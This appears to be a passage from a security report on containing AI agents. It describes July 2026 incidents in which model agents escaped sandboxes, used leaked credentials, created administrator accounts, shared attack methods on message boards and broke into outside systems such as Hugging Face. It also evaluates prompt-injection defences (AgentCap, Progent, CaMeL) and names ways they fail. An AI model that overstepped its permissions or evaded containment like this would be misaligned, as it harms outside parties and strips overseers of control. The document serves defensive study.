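The "probably" entries are judgements, because nobody has repeated these cases with a range of models. AppOmni's test shows why it can be hard to separate the platform's role from the model's. The platform supplied the rights and the list of available agents, but the first agent still had to understand the instruction and pass it on, which a very weak model might have failed to do and a very good one might have refused to do.

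An administrator can find the access that an agent gets without ingenuity by reading the configuration to see whose credentials the agent uses, which files those credentials open and which other agents it can call. This access will stay much the same when the company upgrades the model. Access that takes ingenuity doesn't appear in the configuration, and an upgrade may increase it.

Access can also move from the second kind to the first. Devising a new combination of tools may take a very capable agent, but following a description of one takes much less skill. In July, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied methods from the message board. Once somebody publishes a combination, an administrator has to assume that any agent with the same tools can use it.

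## What narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

The most dependable ways to narrow the gap are to remove the routes an agent could use to reach beyond its permissions and to check each of its actions with software that the model doesn't control. Both can prevent the agent from doing some useful work. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts such a check between an agent and its tools. With GPT-5.4, the success rate of prompt-injection attacks fell from 33% to zero, but the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by about 7 percentage points.

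OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their controls after the incidents of July 2026, mostly with long-established security methods. All three are also adding live monitoring, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Fewer and shorter-lived credentials

Once a credential that nobody needs is deleted, no agent, however capable, can use it to reach another system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Microsoft advises granting an agent higher rights only for the part of a job that needs them, and setting those rights to expire automatically.

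Two of the break-ins depended on the victims' credentials. Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's database with credentials that leaked from a system for testing new packages. If that system had held no credentials, the agent would have gained access only to a test machine. OpenAI's agents needed a Hugging Face user's credential to upload their malicious dataset, and on July 10 they found 14 that still worked. If those 14 had expired, the agents could not have uploaded it then, though this might not have stopped them for long, since other agents had found six more in May.

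Expiry helps much less once an agent controls a machine that keeps receiving new credentials. Some of the credentials that the agents took from Hugging Face's workers were already temporary. Others reached the message board within half an hour, so even a one-hour limit would have left time to use them. In OpenAI's cluster, agents had the key that signs credentials and could make new ones at any time. OpenAI would have had to replace the key to stop them.

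### A separate identity for each agent

OpenAI's first message board worked because many agents used the same credential for the package store. If each agent had used its own identity and the store had kept each identity's files private, no other agent could have read the note of May 12. Separate identities alone wouldn't have prevented the July board, because the rebuilt store let agents create folders without logging in.

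Separate identities also make it easier to shut out one agent. Microsoft warns that when secrets are shared, revoking access is slow and it is easy to miss some of it. On July 20, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages.

An agent with its own identity can still give its credentials to others. AgentCap therefore ties each credential to one agent and one session, and checks who is presenting it. In the AgentCap paper's own tests, it rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session. If Hugging Face's production credentials had worked this way, agents couldn't have used them just by copying them from the message board. They could still have asked the agent that held the credentials to act for them.

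A company can enforce this only on systems it controls. In AISI's incident, an agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing accounts it had created there, and later agents found and used them.

### Closing indirect routes

Of all these changes, network restrictions would have interrupted the Hugging Face attack earliest. The agents got online through the package store just after midnight on July 8, and every later step against Hugging Face depended on that access. OpenAI has since removed the store from its research sandboxes. It now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet either directly or through another service. Network gateways and independent firewalls both enforce this, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from loosening its own restrictions.

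High-risk tests may still use a web cache when a job needs one. A cache is a much narrower opening, but it is still a shared service that could provide a route out. The relay that agents set up on Hugging Face in May went through OpenAI's web cache. A cache's safety therefore depends on which requests it forwards.

Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. It also issued new rules for outside organisations that test the hacking skills of its unreleased models with safeguards reduced. By default, the testers' sandboxes may connect only to the model, and the testers must verify this before every test. That check would have stopped all four of Claude's break-ins at the first outside connection, because each began on a network left open by mistake.

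AISI had opened its network on purpose, so the same check wouldn't have helped. AISI is now adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges and requires a reason for granting internet access. A rule that let agents download tools but not post anything would have stopped the malicious code proposal before the maintainer saw it. But GitHub offers both, so the rule couldn't simply allow or block the whole site.

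Anthropic has published one result on containment. It used software to review transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The tests ran before the new measures were introduced, so they don't show whether the measures work. OpenAI and AISI describe their network changes but give no measurements.

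### Stronger isolation

Isolation makes a possible route harder to use but doesn't remove it. OpenAI now runs untrusted code in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with network limits at each sandbox and separate limits around the whole cluster. Anthropic has moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

A stronger sandbox wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet, because agents had already got online through the store before two of them took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Stronger isolation might have helped more on July 19, when agents broke out of the store's container through a publicly known flaw and then took over a research cluster. At Hugging Face, it might have confined the agents to the workers. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented any of Claude's four break-ins, because none of them began with an escape.

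Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of defeating each layer. If the layers fail independently, it has a 1% chance of defeating both, but if one mistake lets it through both, the chance is still 10%.

Even a 1% chance of success per agent is not very reassuring when there are many agents. About 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack, and if each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The real chance would be lower because the agents' failures are correlated. Still, removing a route protects against any number of agents, whereas making it harder to use may only delay them.

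### Rights for a single action

Network limits and isolation restrict everything an agent does from a given machine. A company can also limit each action separately, for instance with an object capability, which is a reference to one particular thing that also carries the right to use it. A system can give a copying program two open files instead of access to every file, so the program has no general login to misuse.

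AgentCap applies this idea to tools. In its banking example, an agent that has checked the balance can get permission to make one payment within 30 seconds. The recipient must also appear in the user's request or another trusted source, so AgentCap refuses a payment to a name that appears only in a document the agent has read. These checks take less than a millisecond.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a changing list of rules. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list and also checks every revision. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but one that adds any needs approval.

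In their example, a user asks an agent to do what an email of weekly tasks says:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds it and learns that it must summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. The language model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the user's Slack details and posting a message. These add permissions, so they need approval.
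3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The rules narrow automatically, and it can now post only to that person.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails. One contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries, the software refuses, because no rule allows it to send email.
5. The agent posts the summary to the user.

The malicious email might also fool the language model that writes the rules. The model would then propose permission to send email, and a person would have to approve it. Someone who approves everything would let the attack through. But in one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval, so a person would have had far fewer requests to read than if every action had needed approval.

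Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks. In that test, the software automatically approved every revision to the rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on its rules being correct and complete. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack that merely makes the agent give its user a false answer.

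### Tracking where data may go

A permitted action can become harmful if an attacker supplies one of its details, such as an email's recipient. CaMeL, introduced by Google DeepMind in 2025, deals with this by recording where each piece of data came from.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has a second model extract the address, and sends the reminder. The second model reads the email but has no tools. The software running the program records that the address came from an email, which anybody could have written. It sends the reminder if the user's rules already mark that address as trusted, and otherwise it can ask the user.

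An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still change the address, so the software checks the address.

This protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents with CaMeL: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The coordinator copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. As a result, a malicious instruction in the database made the messaging agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately.

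In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had it, and never with the fix.

### How much work the agents still complete

These designs have bigger drawbacks on tasks where the agent has to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested them on 60 such tasks, including some where the agent learns what to do next only after reading a web page. The table compares some of its results with those of Peters-Gill and colleagues, who mostly used simpler tasks.

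| Design, test and model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 38% | 2% |
| Progent, AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 21% | 2% |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| CaMeL, agent teams, GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL, agent teams, GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
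| CaMeL, agent teams, Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 1.5% | 0% |

The figures for tasks completed by Fable 5 leave out those it refused to attempt.

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn because it fixes the program before the agent has seen any data. Its perfect security score there means little, since an agent that can't complete its user's tasks is unlikely to complete an attacker's. Progent can revise its rules, but on long tasks those rules stopped matching the tools the agent needed and eventually blocked nearly all the useful ones.

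In the tests on agent teams, CaMeL lowered the scores of newer models less. GPT-4.1 lost 40 percentage points, GPT-5.5 lost 13 and Fable 5 lost about 7. But newer models don't always lose less. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 fell from 88% to 67%, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 88% to 82%.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the agent-team test without CaMeL, so in that test CaMeL only made the model less useful. The argument for using CaMeL is that stronger attacks might succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

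Stopping the last few successful attacks can leave an agent able to complete far fewer tasks. In *SPA* (2026), which tests a similar design, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without data-flow tracking. Tracking stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. The software rejected about half of the agent's plans, typically because they used untrusted information in a sensitive action.

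*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored 31.0% for usefulness. Progent blocked 88.4% and scored 93.7% for usefulness, which fell to 69.2% on a second benchmark. *Agent-Sentry* also presents its own rival design, so its comparison calls for some caution.

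Most of these tests measure whether an outsider can trick the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring what an agent can reach, because it inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Despite the paper's restrictions on the agent, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. The model's judgement could not have stopped the other 591, since the test bypassed it.

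Even this test doesn't show whether a capable agent could break the software that checks its actions. AgentCap's guarantee holds only if an attacker can't forge its credentials or bypass its tool interface. OpenAI's agents got past a similar barrier in June by exploiting a flaw in the package store to obtain a valid administrator credential. Rules on tool calls also restrict an agent much less if one of its tools is a command line that can run almost any program.

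### Using agents to find the paths first

A company can use agents to search its own systems for paths missing from its attack graph. AISI's test on its cloud platform suggests this can be cheap. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to regularly test its research systems, partly because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap.

Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. It also asks outside testers to have a model inspect the sandbox's settings and then try to escape. The model should have no internet access and ideally be inside a second sandbox, with people watching closely. It should stop and report if it gets out.

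Defenders have some advantages over an intruder. They can give the agent their source code and network settings, repeat the search, and fix what it finds. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no path exists, and an intruder needs only one. If a network has ten paths and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the search will find all ten only about 11% of the time.

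Repeating the search with the same model won't find paths that are beyond its ability. If AISI had tested its hardened range only with GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have judged the network safe a few months before newer models got through. A company therefore needs to search again when a better model appears, and an intruder may get access to that model as soon as the company does.

The search itself carries a risk. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the incident at AISI all began in tests that told agents to hack something.

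### Engineering work and less realistic tests

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but Anthropic says the effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where Claude's break-ins happened.

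Responding to the incidents also interrupted research. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules for designs such as AgentCap and CaMeL. AgentCap's checking software found that the rules for a customer-service agent contradicted each other, so the agent could never delete a customer's record even when it was supposed to. That mistake didn't weaken security, but one just as hard to spot could give an agent too much access.

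Tighter limits can also make safety tests less informative. Without internet access, agents can't download the tools a human attacker would use, so a test may underestimate what the same model could do for a criminal. AISI could put some tools inside the range, but its staff would have to guess which ones the agent might need. OpenAI's agents combined public web services in ways nobody had expected, and a closed range probably wouldn't have revealed that ability.

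AISI hopes fine-grained controls will keep enough realism while preventing agents from acting against outsiders. Anthropic will consider internet access for outside tests of its unreleased models only if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its scope.

### Are the security fundamentals enough?

AISI says standard cyber hygiene is still the most effective response, and many of the details support this. Claude got into outside systems through weak passwords and services that required no login. OpenAI's agents did much of their later work with credentials they had found, and they took over the package store's machine through an already public flaw. ASD (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, gives similarly familiar advice to organisations using agents for cyber defence. It recommends minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, and starting with lower-risk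 uses.

The opposing argument is that permissions set in advance can't contain an agent that finds unknown flaws. An administrator decides what the package store may do for an agent, but a flaw can make the store do something else. The best evidence is that agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July.

A defender of the fundamentals can reply that OpenAI hadn't fully applied them. Separating networks is one of the fundamentals, but the rebuilt store could still connect to the internet. Without that connection, the new flaw might have given agents control of the store but not a way out through it. Separating networks can limit the damage even from flaws an administrator doesn't know about.

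The standard set by "fully" in this reply is hard to meet. AISI misconfigured its hardened range even though outside experts had reviewed the design, and most companies have fewer specialists than AISI. An agent that can search for days at low cost is also more likely to find any remaining mistakes. Firewalls and virtual machines are software too, so they may have unknown flaws. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as important as ever, but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

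The two arguments apply to different kinds of limit. An agent that takes over the package store can ignore any rule the store enforces, but the takeover doesn't give it an internet connection if the store has none. The fundamentals are therefore strongest where a company can do without a connection. A useful agent often needs one. An agent that books travel has to contact the booking site, and some software has to decide which of its requests to allow.
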